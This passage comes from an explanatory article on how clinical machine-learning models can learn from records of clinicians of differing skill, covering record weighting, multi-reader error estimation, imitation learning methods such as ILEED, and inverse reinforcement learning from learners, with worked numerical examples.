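In *Inpatient Clinical Order Patterns Machine-Learned From Teaching Versus Attending-Only Medical Services*, the comparison described earlier, Stanford researchers tested directly whether it matters whose orders a model learns from. Their method counts which orders tend to occur together or follow one another, and it produced similar top suggestions from the two services' orders.

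The mixture formula would predict this for common orders even if trainees were noticeably worse, because a list only has to put useful orders above useless ones. Suppose attendings order a recommended test for 90% of patients and an unnecessary one for 10%, while trainees order them for 60% and 30%. Any mixture of the two groups' records ranks the recommended test first, even if all the records come from trainees. The ranking would reverse only if trainees ordered the unnecessary test more often than the recommended one and also supplied enough of the records.

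The trainees on the teaching service were also supervised, so both sets of records may include hardly any trainees like the one in the night-time example, who is right 40% of the time.

The other Stanford test used hospital records from 2010 to 2013 to sort 1,822 clinicians by their patients' outcomes. For each clinician, the researchers compared how many patients died within 30 days with how many they would expect to die given how ill the patients were. They classed 397 as low-mortality and 110 as high-mortality. They then matched patients so that the groups had similar recorded characteristics, and trained models to produce lists of orders for six common reasons for admission, such as pneumonia and chest pain.

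| | All clinicians | Low-mortality clinicians | Hospital's own order lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the training data | 5,230 | 1,046 | – |
| Agreement with guidelines (AUC, range over six diagnoses) | 0.86–0.91 | 0.79–0.84 | 0.65–0.77 |
| Agreement with orders for patients who did better than expected (mean AUC) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

*Quality of the suggested orders in the Stanford test*

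The model trained on all clinicians had a higher AUC than the one trained on the low-mortality clinicians, and both did better than the lists that hospital staff had written by hand. The researchers concluded that learning from all clinicians is at least as robust as learning from a select group.

This surprising result deserves some weight because guidelines don't depend on what the hospital's doctors usually do. But the model trained on everyone had data from five times as many patients. An order that one patient in 200 receives would appear about 26 times in that data and about five times in the low-mortality model's data, where chance could easily move the count by two or three. The low-mortality model may have done worse because its lists were noisier, even if the doctors it learned from were better.

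The researchers describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error from learning from the wrong people, and variance is the error from having too few records. Suppose good doctors place a certain order for a share $p$ of patients, and the average doctor's rate differs from theirs by $b$. A developer could estimate $p$ from $n$ patients of good doctors or from $N$ patients of all doctors. The larger group gives the smaller expected squared error when

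$$b^2 < p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

If good doctors place an order for 10% of patients, and the groups have the Stanford sizes of 1,046 and 5,230, including everyone helps only when $b$ is below about 0.8 percentage points. For a single diagnosis that makes up a sixth of each group, the limit is about 2 points. With a hundred times as many patients in both groups, these limits become ten times smaller. More data weakens the case for including everyone because variance shrinks while bias stays the same, so the Stanford result may not apply to a hospital network with millions of admissions.

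Training a model on 1,046 patients drawn at random from all clinicians' patients would help show which explanation is right. If that model still matched guidelines better than the low-mortality model, sample size couldn't be the reason.

The low-mortality clinicians also may not have been much better than the others. An average doctor who treats 40 patients, each with a 5% risk of dying, has a 13% chance of seeing no deaths and so looking excellent. Hospital patients see many clinicians, so a good result partly reflects the team. If sorting by mortality captured little real skill, training the low-mortality model discarded four-fifths of the data for almost no benefit. And the researchers sorted clinicians by patient mortality rather than seniority, so the test provides little evidence about trainees in particular.

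Comparing a model's recommendations with the orders written for patients who did better than expected is a weaker test. Those patients presumably had all sorts of doctors, so the test favors a model trained on all sorts of doctors. They may also have done well because they were less ill than their records suggested.

Researchers have kept trying to identify the best doctors. *Deep Causal Behavioral Policy Learning (2025)* trains a large model to predict the sequence of actions that clinicians take as information about a patient arrives. Separately, it uses statistical methods for estimating cause and effect to identify the clinicians whose patients would be expected to do best. Its premise is that doctors' behaviour contains knowledge they have built up over years of practice and may never have put into words. That is compatible with the Stanford result, since a crowd of doctors holds such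 knowledge too. But if the causal estimates are better than a simple comparison of actual and expected deaths, choosing the best doctors could help more than it did at Stanford.

### Rare and urgent decisions

A model can easily learn common orders from a crowd of doctors, because there are many records and little disagreement. Neither is true of the night-time condition, because few experienced doctors treat it and most doctors who treat it get it wrong. If the model got one such decision wrong, an AUC averaged over hundreds of orders would hardly change.

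A list of orders also leaves out timing. Two doctors may both order antibiotics for sepsis, one within half an hour and the other after six hours. A model that predicts the day's orders would treat the two records as the same. Comparing order lists therefore can't show whether trainees act later than attendings, or whether a model would learn the delay. Small errors can also build up when each action changes the next situation, which matters more for a surgical robot than for a list of suggestions.

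The choice of test can hide the problem. Wang and colleagues scored ClinicNet on how well it predicted what clinicians ordered, and it beat both simpler algorithms and checklists written by committees. But this score counts a copied mistake as a success. In the night-time condition, a model that always gave the wrong treatment would agree with 52.5% of the records, compared with 47.5% for one that always gave the right treatment, so a developer who relied on this score would pick the model that is wrong for every patient.

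## How can training give more weight to better clinicians?

A developer can keep trainees' records in the training data while giving more weight to records from better clinicians. The weights can come from a learning curve, from how closely a doctor's labels agree with other doctors' labels, or from a skill estimate that the model learns along with the policy.

### Weights from a learning curve

The simplest method multiplies each record's penalty in behavioural cloning by a fixed weight $w_i$:

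$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Four records with a weight of 0.25 then pull on the model as hard as one record with a weight of 1. In the night-time example, where trainees supply 85% of the records, giving them a weight of 0.25 changes the model's probability of the right treatment from 47.5% to

$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.85 \times 0.4}{0.15 + 0.25 \times 0.85} \approx 0.61$$

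A model that recommends the most likely action therefore goes from always wrong to always right. Any trainee weight below about 0.71 would do the same. But if the trainees were right only 20% of the time instead of 40%, a weight of 0.25 would leave the probability at 49%, and the model would again be wrong for every patient.

Weighting also makes the data noisier. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information as the weighted set:

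$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 200 records from experienced clinicians each get a weight of 1 and 800 trainee records each get 0.25, the weights add up to 400 and their squares to 250. The effective sample size is then 400²/250 = 640, compared with 200 if the trainee records were dropped and 1,000 if all records were weighted equally.

Effective sample size measures only noise, and equal weights always make it largest, so a developer can't use it to choose weights. The 800 trainee records still carry half of the total weight, so half of any difference between the trainees' habits and the experienced doctors' stays in the model.

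The best weight balances the two problems. Suppose experienced doctors place an order for a share $p$ of patients, and trainees place it at a rate that differs by $b$. With $n_t$ trainee records, the weight that gives the smallest expected squared error is roughly

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + n_t\, b^2 / \big(p(1-p)\big)}$$

Suppose experienced doctors place an order for 10% of patients and there are 800 trainee records. If the trainees' rate differs by about 1.8 percentage points, the right weight for their records is 0.25. If it differs by 5 points, the weight should be about 0.04. With 80,000 trainee records, proportionally more records from experienced doctors, and the original 1.8-point gap, the weight should be about 0.003, because the experienced doctors' records are then plentiful enough on their own. The right weight depends on the particular order and the amount of data, neither of which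 can be read from a learning curve.

Someone also has to decide how to turn a learning curve into a weight. One option is to divide the experienced surgeons' rate of bad results by the novices' rate. For open prostatectomy, recurrence rates of 10.7% and 17.9% would give novices a weight of 0.6. For robot-assisted surgery, data from the same surgeons would give novices a weight of about 0.91 based on recurrence but about 0.74 based on positive margins.

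Fixed weights have no effect in situations where trainees make all the decisions. If every record of a situation has the same weight, such as 0.25, the weights cancel out and a flexible model learns what it would have learned without them. This would happen if trainees made every decision at night and the model received the hour of admission.

The weights also depend on experience rather than skill, so an eccentric doctor with 30 years in practice gets full weight and an unusually good trainee gets a quarter. The method can correct a mistake that most trainees share only if experienced doctors avoid it and treat enough of the same patients.

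### Several readers for each case

When several doctors label the same patients, a developer can estimate each doctor's accuracy without knowing their experience or having a reference standard. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate errors in patient records. According to a review by Walter and Irwig (1988), *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, they tried it on five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

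The problem is circular. Measuring the doctors' accuracy requires the right answers, and working out the right answers requires knowing how accurate each doctor is. The method starts with a guess and then improves both estimates in turn:

1. Take the majority's answer for each patient as a first guess at the truth.
2. Calculate each reader's error rates as if that guess were correct.
3. Use the error rates to calculate the probability that each patient has the disease.
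4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing, counting a patient with a 30% probability as 0.3 of a sick patient and 0.7 of a healthy one.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

$$\mu = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Here $p$ is the share of patients who have the disease, $a$ is the probability that the readers give this set of answers if the patient has it, and $b$ is the same probability if the patient doesn't. The method assumes that readers make errors independently, so $a$ and $b$ are each a product of one probability per reader.

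In a real example from Walter and Irwig's review, three experienced readers checked chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining around the lungs. By majority vote, 76 men had it. Reader 2 disagreed with the others most often, missing 19 of those 76 and reporting thickening in 59 men whom both others had cleared.

| Who reported thickening | Men | Majority vote | Probability after one round | Final probability |
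|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 only | 23 | No | 10% | 27% |
| Reader 2 only | 59 | No | 2% | 6% |
| Reader 3 only | 21 | No | 10% | 27% |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 12 | Yes | 90% | 95% |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 11 | Yes | 90% | 95% |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 | Yes | 98% | 99% |

*Probability of thickening, calculated from the published counts and error rates*

A lone report from reader 1 counts for much more than one from reader 2, whereas a majority vote would discard both.

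The method needs at least three readers. With two, there are five unknowns (two error rates for each reader and the share of patients with the disease), but the readers' answers provide only three independent numbers. With three, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers, so none are left to test whether the readers' errors are independent. A fourth reader makes that test possible.

It is doubtful that clinicians make errors independently. Walter and Irwig point out that clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients in similar ways. If two of three readers share errors, the third can look less skilful for that reason alone. The X-ray data are consistent with reader 2 being worse than the other two, reader 2 using different criteria, or readers 1 and 3 making the same mistakes.

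Suppose an attending and two of the residents who missed complete heart block 87% of the time read a large set of ECGs, a tenth of which show the condition. The attending recognises 90% of the heart blocks and each resident 13%, and each reader raises a false alarm on 1% of the other ECGs. If the residents' errors are independent, the method can estimate all of these rates from enough ECGs. It then gives an ECG that only the attending flagged an 89% probability of showing heart block, although two of the three readers cleared it.

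Now suppose both residents recognise the same 13% of heart blocks, because those are the easy ones, and nobody raises false alarms. Among 1,000 ECGs with 100 heart blocks, the attending flags 90 and both residents flag the same 13 of those. The method estimates that there were only 13 heart blocks and counts the attending's other 77 flags as false alarms. It can therefore correct a mistake that most trainees make only if they make it on different patients.

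### Learning the readers and the diagnosis together

Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, extended the method by training a diagnostic model at the same time as estimating the readers' accuracy. The image itself then helps to settle disagreements. Each reader's positive label adds a fixed amount to the evidence for disease:

$$\text{weight}_j = \ln\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j} + \ln\frac{\beta_j}{1-\beta_j}$$

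where $\alpha_j$ is the reader's sensitivity and $\beta_j$ is the specificity, the share of healthy patients the reader clears.

They tested the method on 2,115 suspicious regions in mammograms, all with biopsy results, using five simulated radiologists. The best had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which gives a weight of 5.1. The three novices had sensitivities of 55% to 60%, and their weights add up to only 2.3, so the best radiologist could outvote all three. The resulting model had an AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.882 for a model trained on majority votes and 0.915 for one trained on the biopsy results. With one expert and seven novices, the method still scored 0.906. However, the simulated novices made independent errors by design, and that assumption is the least likely to hold for real trainees.

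The gains were less certain with real radiologists. Four of them rated 75 breast lesions on MRI scans. The model's AUC rose from 0.828 with majority votes to 0.879, but the estimated labels were barely better than the majority's (0.944 compared with 0.937). With only 75 lesions, either difference could be largely due to chance.

Raykar and colleagues also let the developer state in advance how accurate each reader probably is. This works like adding imaginary earlier cases, such as 10 cancers of which an attending found nine. The imaginary cases make up half of the sensitivity estimate after the attending has read 10 real cancers, and about 1% after 1,000. The reader's experience can therefore set the starting estimate, which their later labels gradually replace. A strong enough starting belief in the attending's specificity could also prevent the mistake in the heart block example, but the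 answer would then come from the developer's opinion of the attending.

Researchers rarely have every doctor label every image in a large collection. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) used 126,522 photographs of the retina that ophthalmologists had graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. Some graders were trainees in their last year of residency. Two doctors grading the same image agreed only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw an image again repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time.

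In their network, a shared part processed the image and fed 31 separate outputs. Thirty outputs each predicted the grades of one doctor who had labelled at least 1,000 images, and the last predicted the grades of the remaining doctors. The researchers then learned how much weight to give each output. They tested the models on 3,547 images for which three retina specialists had discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

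| Training method | Wrong grades |
|---|---|
| Predict the doctors' average opinion | 23.8% |
| Estimate the true labels first, with a method like Dawid and Skene's | 23.7% |
| Predict each doctor separately, then average | 21.9% |
| Predict each doctor separately, then take a weighted average | 20.6% |

*Errors in grading diabetic eye disease*

More than half of the improvement came from predicting each doctor's grades separately, before any weighting. Letting the weights vary from image to image didn't help, which suggests that these doctors did not differ much in the kinds of image they graded well.

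The weights have a weakness that the error rates don't show. Guan and colleagues chose them so that the outputs for some doctors would predict the grades that other doctors had given. A doctor whose grades resemble everyone else's therefore tends to get a high weight. If most doctors overlooked the same early sign of disease, the few who noticed it would predict their colleagues' grades badly and could get lower weights even though they were right.

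Random errors do much less damage. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the same researchers replaced 80% of the labels with random wrong ones. The network trained on them misread only 8.2% of new digits, compared with 1.0% for a network trained on correct labels. They calculated that 60,000 labels with this much noise should be worth about 1,150 correct ones, and in practice they were worth about 1,000. In terms of effective sample size, each noisy label counted for about a fiftieth of a correct one.

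### Doctors who rate medical language models

Developers of medical language models also rely on several doctors to grade the models' answers. Giving more weight to experienced graders would make sense if experience improved their grading, but recent papers give little evidence on whether it does.

*Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2025) had 17 physicians evaluate a diagnostic chatbot. About 71% had more than 10 years of clinical practice and the rest had 6 to 10. The study included no novices, had few raters and did not compare subgroups, so it couldn't show whether experience changes the ratings. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) used three raters with formal psychiatric training, whose scores it treated as a reference rather than the absolute truth.

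The largest analysis, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), suggests that general differences between raters matter little. It covered 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether chatbots' answers met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while the criterion explained 15.8%. Most of the rest depended on the individual case. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

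The 2.4% measures how lenient the physicians were overall, not how skilled they were. Two physicians who each pass 77% of answers count as the same, even if one picks the right answers to pass and the other picks at random. The analysis also didn't include experience. It found no benefit from judging within one's own specialty, but it relied on guesses about each physician's specialty based on the cases they received, so it could easily have missed a benefit.

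Borgohain and Mariathas did find one cause of disagreement that developers can fix. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a question left out context or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Writing clearer test questions may therefore help more than weighting the raters, although these flaws also explained only about 3% of the variation.

Raters sometimes disagree about what a good answer is. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when they barely agree. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and the psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one psychiatrist put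 safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context.

Dawid and Skene's method would assume this question has one right answer and give the lowest weight to whoever was outnumbered. Averaging the answers would be little better, since the result could be a response that none of the three psychiatrists would choose. Three raters are too few to show how common each view is among psychiatrists, but the study does show that certified specialists can differ consistently without any of them being unskilled.

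### Estimating skill from treatment records

Methods that compare readers don't transfer easily to treatment, because usually only one decision exists for each patient at each moment. Two doctors may never treat the same patient, so a model has to estimate their skill from decisions about similar patients.

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, proposed a way to do this called ILEED. It learns one good policy and, for each demonstrator in each situation, a skill level between 0 and 1. Their paper calls this level expertise, but it describes the quality of the decisions and doesn't use a count of past cases. The formula is

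$$\rho_i(s) = \sigma\big(f(s) \cdot \omega_i\big)$$

where $f(s)$ is a list of numbers for how much each of several hidden abilities matters in situation $s$, $\omega_i$ lists how good demonstrator $i$ is at each ability, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The demonstrator then acts according to a mixture of the best policy $\pi^*$ and random choice among the $|A|$ available actions:

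$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

If one of the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor in the sepsis data were always best for a certain patient, a doctor with a skill level of 0.5 would choose it 52% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time. Training adjusts the policy, the abilities and the skill levels together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. The developer has to supply the identity of each demonstrator, but doesn't have to rank them or provide outcomes. If every skill level is 1, the method becomes ordinary behavioural cloning.

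ILEED outperformed the methods it was compared with in 21 of 23 settings. The settings included simple grid games, a robot arm and chess endgames, but none were medical. In one grid game, nine of the ten simulated demonstrators acted almost entirely at random. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91 in that game, compared with 0.18 for behavioural cloning. In the robot arm task, six people of varying ability demonstrated how to place a nut on a rod. ILEED succeeded 66% of the time on average across different mixtures of those people, compared with 62% for the best form of cloning. When everyone's demonstrations were included, both methods succeeded 78% of the time.

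Beliaev and colleagues sorted chess players into five groups by rating, without giving the model the ratings. The estimated skill levels were in the correct order, from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, but the top two groups differed by only 0.0001.

Chess players and robot operators may not make the same kinds of mistake as doctors, so it helps to apply ILEED to the night-time example. Suppose the training data identifies who made each decision, and the model can set the skill levels for this condition freely. With two treatments, the formula can only represent a doctor's choices as lying between the best policy and an even split. Trainees who are right 40% of the time are close to an even split, so treating them as guessing fits their records only slightly worse. Treating the experienced doctors as guessing fits much worse, because they agree with each other 90% of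 the time. ILEED therefore picks the right treatment, even though most of the records show the wrong one.

This works only while the trainees are nearly guessing. If they are right less than about 32% of the time, their agreement on the wrong treatment outweighs the experienced doctors' agreement on the right one.

A doctor who is consistently wrong causes the opposite problem. Suppose one doctor supplies 5% of the records and always gives the wrong treatment, while equally experienced colleagues give the right one 60% of the time. The colleagues' choices look like guesses, and only the doctor who is always wrong appears to follow a firm policy. ILEED therefore picks the wrong treatment, although 57% of the records show the right one.

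ILEED can also give each doctor a single skill level for all situations, which helps in both examples. The final column below assumes that the model estimates these levels mostly from other conditions. On those conditions, experienced doctors are right 90% of the time, trainees are right 55% of the time, and the eccentric is as skilled as the colleagues.

| | Plain copying | Trainee weight of 0.25 | ILEED, skill estimated for this condition | ILEED, one skill level per doctor |
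|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees right 40% of the time | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Trainees right 20% of the time | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| One consistent eccentric | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |

*Treatment that each method recommends in the invented examples*

A doctor's record on other conditions is useful because skill is hard to distinguish from stubbornness within a single condition. But that record can mislead when skills don't carry over, as with a heart specialist who treats kidney patients. Beliaev and colleagues found that giving each demonstrator a single skill level worked poorly in a test where each of three simulated demonstrators was good at only one of three tasks. Using a separate level for each task let the model combine their strengths. When the demonstrators acted almost at random outside their own tasks, the model earned a reward of 0.70, compared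 with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. Separate levels brought no improvement in the researchers' other three experiments.

ILEED can also mistake reasonable variation for error. If every doctor gives drug A to 80% of similar-looking patients, the best policy may be to give it to 80% of them. But the data fit equally well if A is right for everyone and all the doctors have a skill level of 0.6, since $0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8$. Beliaev and colleagues proved that the model can rule out the second explanation if certain conditions hold, mainly that it has correctly learned which abilities each situation requires and that situations share those abilities. If the 20% who received another drug had mottled skin that nobody recorded, concluding that A is right for everyone would harm patients like them.

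### Mistakes that are not random

A newer method drops the assumption that bad decisions are random. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, treat each demonstrator's records as a mixture of one good policy and one poor policy, both of which all the demonstrators share:

$$\rho_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\,\rho^{*}(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\,\rho^{\text{poor}}(s,a)$$

Here $\rho_i(s,a)$ is how often situation $s$ and action $a$ appear together in demonstrator $i$'s records, and $\alpha_i$ is the share of those records that come from the good policy. When most trainees share a mistake, this model fits much better than ILEED does, because the poor policy can be a specific wrong habit.

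The method separates the two policies by training a network to predict which doctor produced each record. If one doctor uses the good policy more often than another, records that look typical of the first doctor are more likely to be good. The method alternates between scoring the records and re-estimating each $\alpha_i$, and restarts if the estimates are nearly identical.

These steps can sort the records into two groups but can't show which group is better. In the night-time example, the records are equally consistent with experienced doctors being right 90% of the time and trainees 40%, or experienced doctors 10% and trainees 60%. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check a few records. They used five checks in the main experiments, and one worked about as well. Very few checks can thus distinguish a skilled minority from a misguided one, provided the expert doesn't share the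 mistake.

Researchers tested the method on simulated robots with six demonstrators, each of whom supplied 5,000 records. The method estimated each demonstrator's share of good records almost exactly when that share was between 10% and 90%. With this method, a four-legged robot earned a reward of about 6,080, compared with about 1,430 with ILEED and 5,660 with another method trained only on the good records. The comparison with ILEED is somewhat unfair, because ILEED learned only from the fixed records, while the new method also let the robot practise.

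Letting the model practise in a simulator mattered most when the demonstrators were all poor. When only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's records were good, the first stage labelled too many records as good. For one robot, only 43% of the records labelled good really were. Practising and relabelling the records raised this to 92%. Interns in the same year may be about as similar to each other as these demonstrators were, but a hospital can't let an unfinished model practise on patients.

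Case mix would also cause problems in a hospital, where a network could often identify the doctor from the patient alone, since a heart specialist's records are full of heart patients. The method might then treat a difference in patients as a difference in skill. It also assumes a single shared poor policy, which seems too simple for trainees who each have their own bad habits.

### Several policies in the same records

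All of these methods require records of who made each decision. Without them, a model can still be used to look for distinct patterns of treatment. *Modeling Diverse Treatment Policies from Observational Health Data* (Ejilemele, 2025) describes a method that learns several policies from a fixed set of records, even if the number of clinicians is unknown. It adds a hidden variable for treatment style, which the model infers from a sequence of decisions.

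On simulated data and MIMIC's hospital records, the model predicted the next action better than the methods it was compared with. In plots of the MIMIC results, the policies differed in ways that made clinical sense. But nobody knows the true policies of the doctors in MIMIC, so this is only modest evidence that the model found them.

The method also doesn't rank the policies it finds. A small group of patients who received unusual treatment may have had an excellent doctor or an eccentric one, and the decisions alone look much the same either way. Researchers could judge the policies by what happened to the patients or by an inferred reward, which some have used to discard poor treatment courses.

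Comparing treatment policies by patient outcomes takes a lot of data. If 10% of patients die under one policy and 8% under another, researchers would need about 3,200 patients under each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if case mix were identical. A rare style of treatment may not have that many patients.

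## Can a model infer goals from someone who is still learning?

Developers could also judge a treatment policy by inferring clinicians' goals from their decisions and scoring the policy against those goals. However, standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the clinician is nearly optimal and never changes, so it can mistake a beginner's errors for preferences. Researchers can avoid some of these mistakes by modelling how the person learns, and a learner sometimes reveals more about their goals than an expert does. The evidence for this comes from proofs and simulations, not from data on doctors.

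### Mistakes read as preferences

In an invented example, a trainee treats 200 patients in septic shock who look alike in the records, and gives each one either a vasopressor or more fluid. The vasopressor is better for all of them. The trainee wants the patients to survive but doesn't know at first that the vasopressor is better, and gives it to only 20 of the first 100. By the second hundred, the trainee has mostly learned this and gives it to 80.

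With two options, the Boltzmann formula converts the share $p$ of patients who received the vasopressor into a difference in value:

$$Q(\text{vasopressor}) - Q(\text{fluid}) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $\beta = 1$, the first 100 patients give a difference of −1.39, so the trainee seems to prefer fluid. The second 100 give +1.39, and all 200 together give zero, as if the trainee had no preference between the treatments.

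Suppose the reward function has one component for survival and another for the side effects of vasopressors, which can cut off blood flow to the fingers and toes. The first 100 records then fit a trainee who gives great weight to avoiding those side effects. A model trained to maximise the reward inferred from these records would give fluid to every patient, which is worse than what the trainee did.

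The standard method can't detect that the trainee improved. It multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded decisions, and the product is the same in any order, so shuffling the 200 records would not change the inferred goal.

Economists often interpret the formula differently. Rawat and Rust explain that in this interpretation, the person always picks the best option, but partly for reasons the researcher can't see, so the choices only look random. The trainee would then have had a good reason each time they gave fluid, so this interpretation doesn't allow for consistent mistakes either.

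### What a change of mind reveals

Experts' records also leave their goals partly ambiguous. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about demonstrations in one fixed environment. For example, if a drug both raises blood pressure and protects the kidneys, the records of doctors who always give it don't show which effect they wanted.

Giles and Chan (2020) showed in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* that a learner can resolve some of this ambiguity. In their simplest example, a person chooses between two actions. One usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but with probability $\epsilon$ the fruits swap. An observer sees the actions and the fruit and tries to work out which fruit the person likes.

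An expert knows the odds and reveals a preference by choosing the action that usually produces the fruit they want. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, both actions have the same odds and the choice reveals nothing. A learner doesn't know the odds, so their first choice is a guess, but their reaction to the result is informative. Someone who gets an apple and repeats the action probably likes apples, while someone who switches probably wanted a banana. This reaction is equally informative for any value of $\epsilon$, because the learner is responding only to which fruit arrived.

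For example, suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, $\beta = 1$, and the learner judges an action by the one fruit it has produced. The learner's reaction then raises the observer's belief in the matching preference from 50% to 73%. One choice by an expert raises that belief to 83% if $\epsilon$ is 0.1, but only to 60% if $\epsilon$ is 0.4.

A trainee might try a new sedative and find that the patient stays calm but needs the ventilator for an extra day. If the trainee uses the drug again, they probably care more about keeping the patient calm than about avoiding the extra day. A model can learn this only if the records include the results the trainee saw.

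Giles and Chan's method runs a separate simulated learner for each candidate reward function. For each new attempt at the task, it does the following:

1. Each simulated learner gives a probability to the actions that the real learner took.
2. The method shifts belief towards the candidates whose learners gave those actions a high probability.
3. Each simulated learner scores the real result by its own candidate reward and updates its behaviour.

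One test used a simulated learner that moved around a grid of 25 squares and sometimes slipped sideways. One square was a hole, and two gave rewards, each worth a whole number of points from 0 to 4. An observer trying to infer the rewards started with a 4% belief in each of the 25 possible combinations. After 181 attempts, an observer who assumed the learner wasn't changing had barely more than 4% belief in the true combination. Treating an unchanging demonstrator as a learner was about as bad.

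A roughly correct model of learning did much better. A setting from 0 to 1, which varied between learners, controlled how much a learner judged a move by the final result of the attempt rather than by their current estimate of the position it led to. When the true setting was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 ended with at least 20% belief in the true reward, up from 4%. The other 24 candidate rewards could still share most of the belief.

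In the grid, learners could reveal more about their goals than experts did when choices were noisy ($\beta = 2$), but experts revealed more when choices were reliable ($\beta = 10$). Giles and Chan explain that an expert keeps answering the same highly informative question, while a learner answers many different questions that are each less informative.

A simpler remedy is to leave out the early records. Researchers often let people practise before recording them, and Giles and Chan's results support this, because assuming the learner wasn't changing caused the most error in the earliest attempts. In the septic shock example, dropping the first 100 patients would give the right answer. But a developer rarely knows when a doctor stopped learning, and the surgeons in the open prostatectomy study were still improving after 200 operations.

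The timing of a change can also show how strongly someone prefers one option to another. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied a person who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. Under one common learning rule, the person tries every option equally often and drops an option once its results are clearly worse. A smaller disadvantage takes longer to detect, and the number of tries needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of the disadvantage. If a doctor followed this rule, a drug they dropped after 10 patients would have about twice the disadvantage of one they dropped after 40.

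Guo and colleagues proved that the observer's error can't shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the person tries the option. So if a doctor quickly stops prescribing a harmful drug, as a good doctor should, an observer can only roughly estimate how harmful it is.

The observer also has to know the learner's rule. Suppose a protocol makes a doctor try each of three drugs on 30 patients and then use the best one from then on. The recorded choices show which drug did best but not by how much, because the doctor would have given each of the others to 30 patients whether they were nearly as good or far worse.

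### Methods that follow a learner's progress

Simulating a learner for every candidate reward is practical only when there are few candidates. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, instead calculated the reward directly from two successive policies of the same learner, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. They assumed that the learner correctly judges how good each action is under the old policy, and then makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on those values. In that case,

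$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln \pi_2(a \mid s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s') \,\|\, \pi_2(\cdot \mid s')\big)\big]\Big)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the policy changed in the next situation $s'$. The first term reflects everything the learner expects to follow from an action, and the second corrects for later rewards so that only the immediate one remains. The result can differ from the true reward, but only in ways that don't change which policy is best.

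In a small grid world, a learner moved at random at first and scored −19.7. One improvement to its policy raised the score to 0.72. The method recovered a reward from those two policies alone, and the best policy for that reward scored 5.68, the highest possible. This shows how an observer can outperform the learner it watches, because the way the learner improves shows the goal before the learner has reached it.

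The method was less accurate when it had to estimate the policies from samples of behaviour. The observer still outscored three of four kinds of learner, but the fourth, which used Q-learning, scored 3.99 to the observer's 3.65. Jacq and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots, using a scale on which the learner's first observed policy scored 0 and its last scored 1. The observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three robots, but −0.99 on a one-legged hopping robot, which was worse than the learner's first policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the learner fell so often early in training that lying on the ground looked like a goal.

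Every policy in the sequence is supposed to be better than the one before, but Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, point out that people make mistakes as they learn and sometimes get worse. They replaced this condition with a weaker one, that the learner changes in the direction that seems to increase reward fastest:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha_t \nabla_\theta J(\theta_t, \omega)$$

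Here $\theta_t$ is a list of numbers that describes the learner's policy at stage $t$, $\alpha_t$ is the size of the step, and $J$ is the policy's expected total reward. The weights $\omega$ represent how much the learner cares about each component of the reward. The method searches for the weights that best predict the learner's actual steps. A step that is too large can make the policy worse, so the method doesn't require the learner to improve every time.

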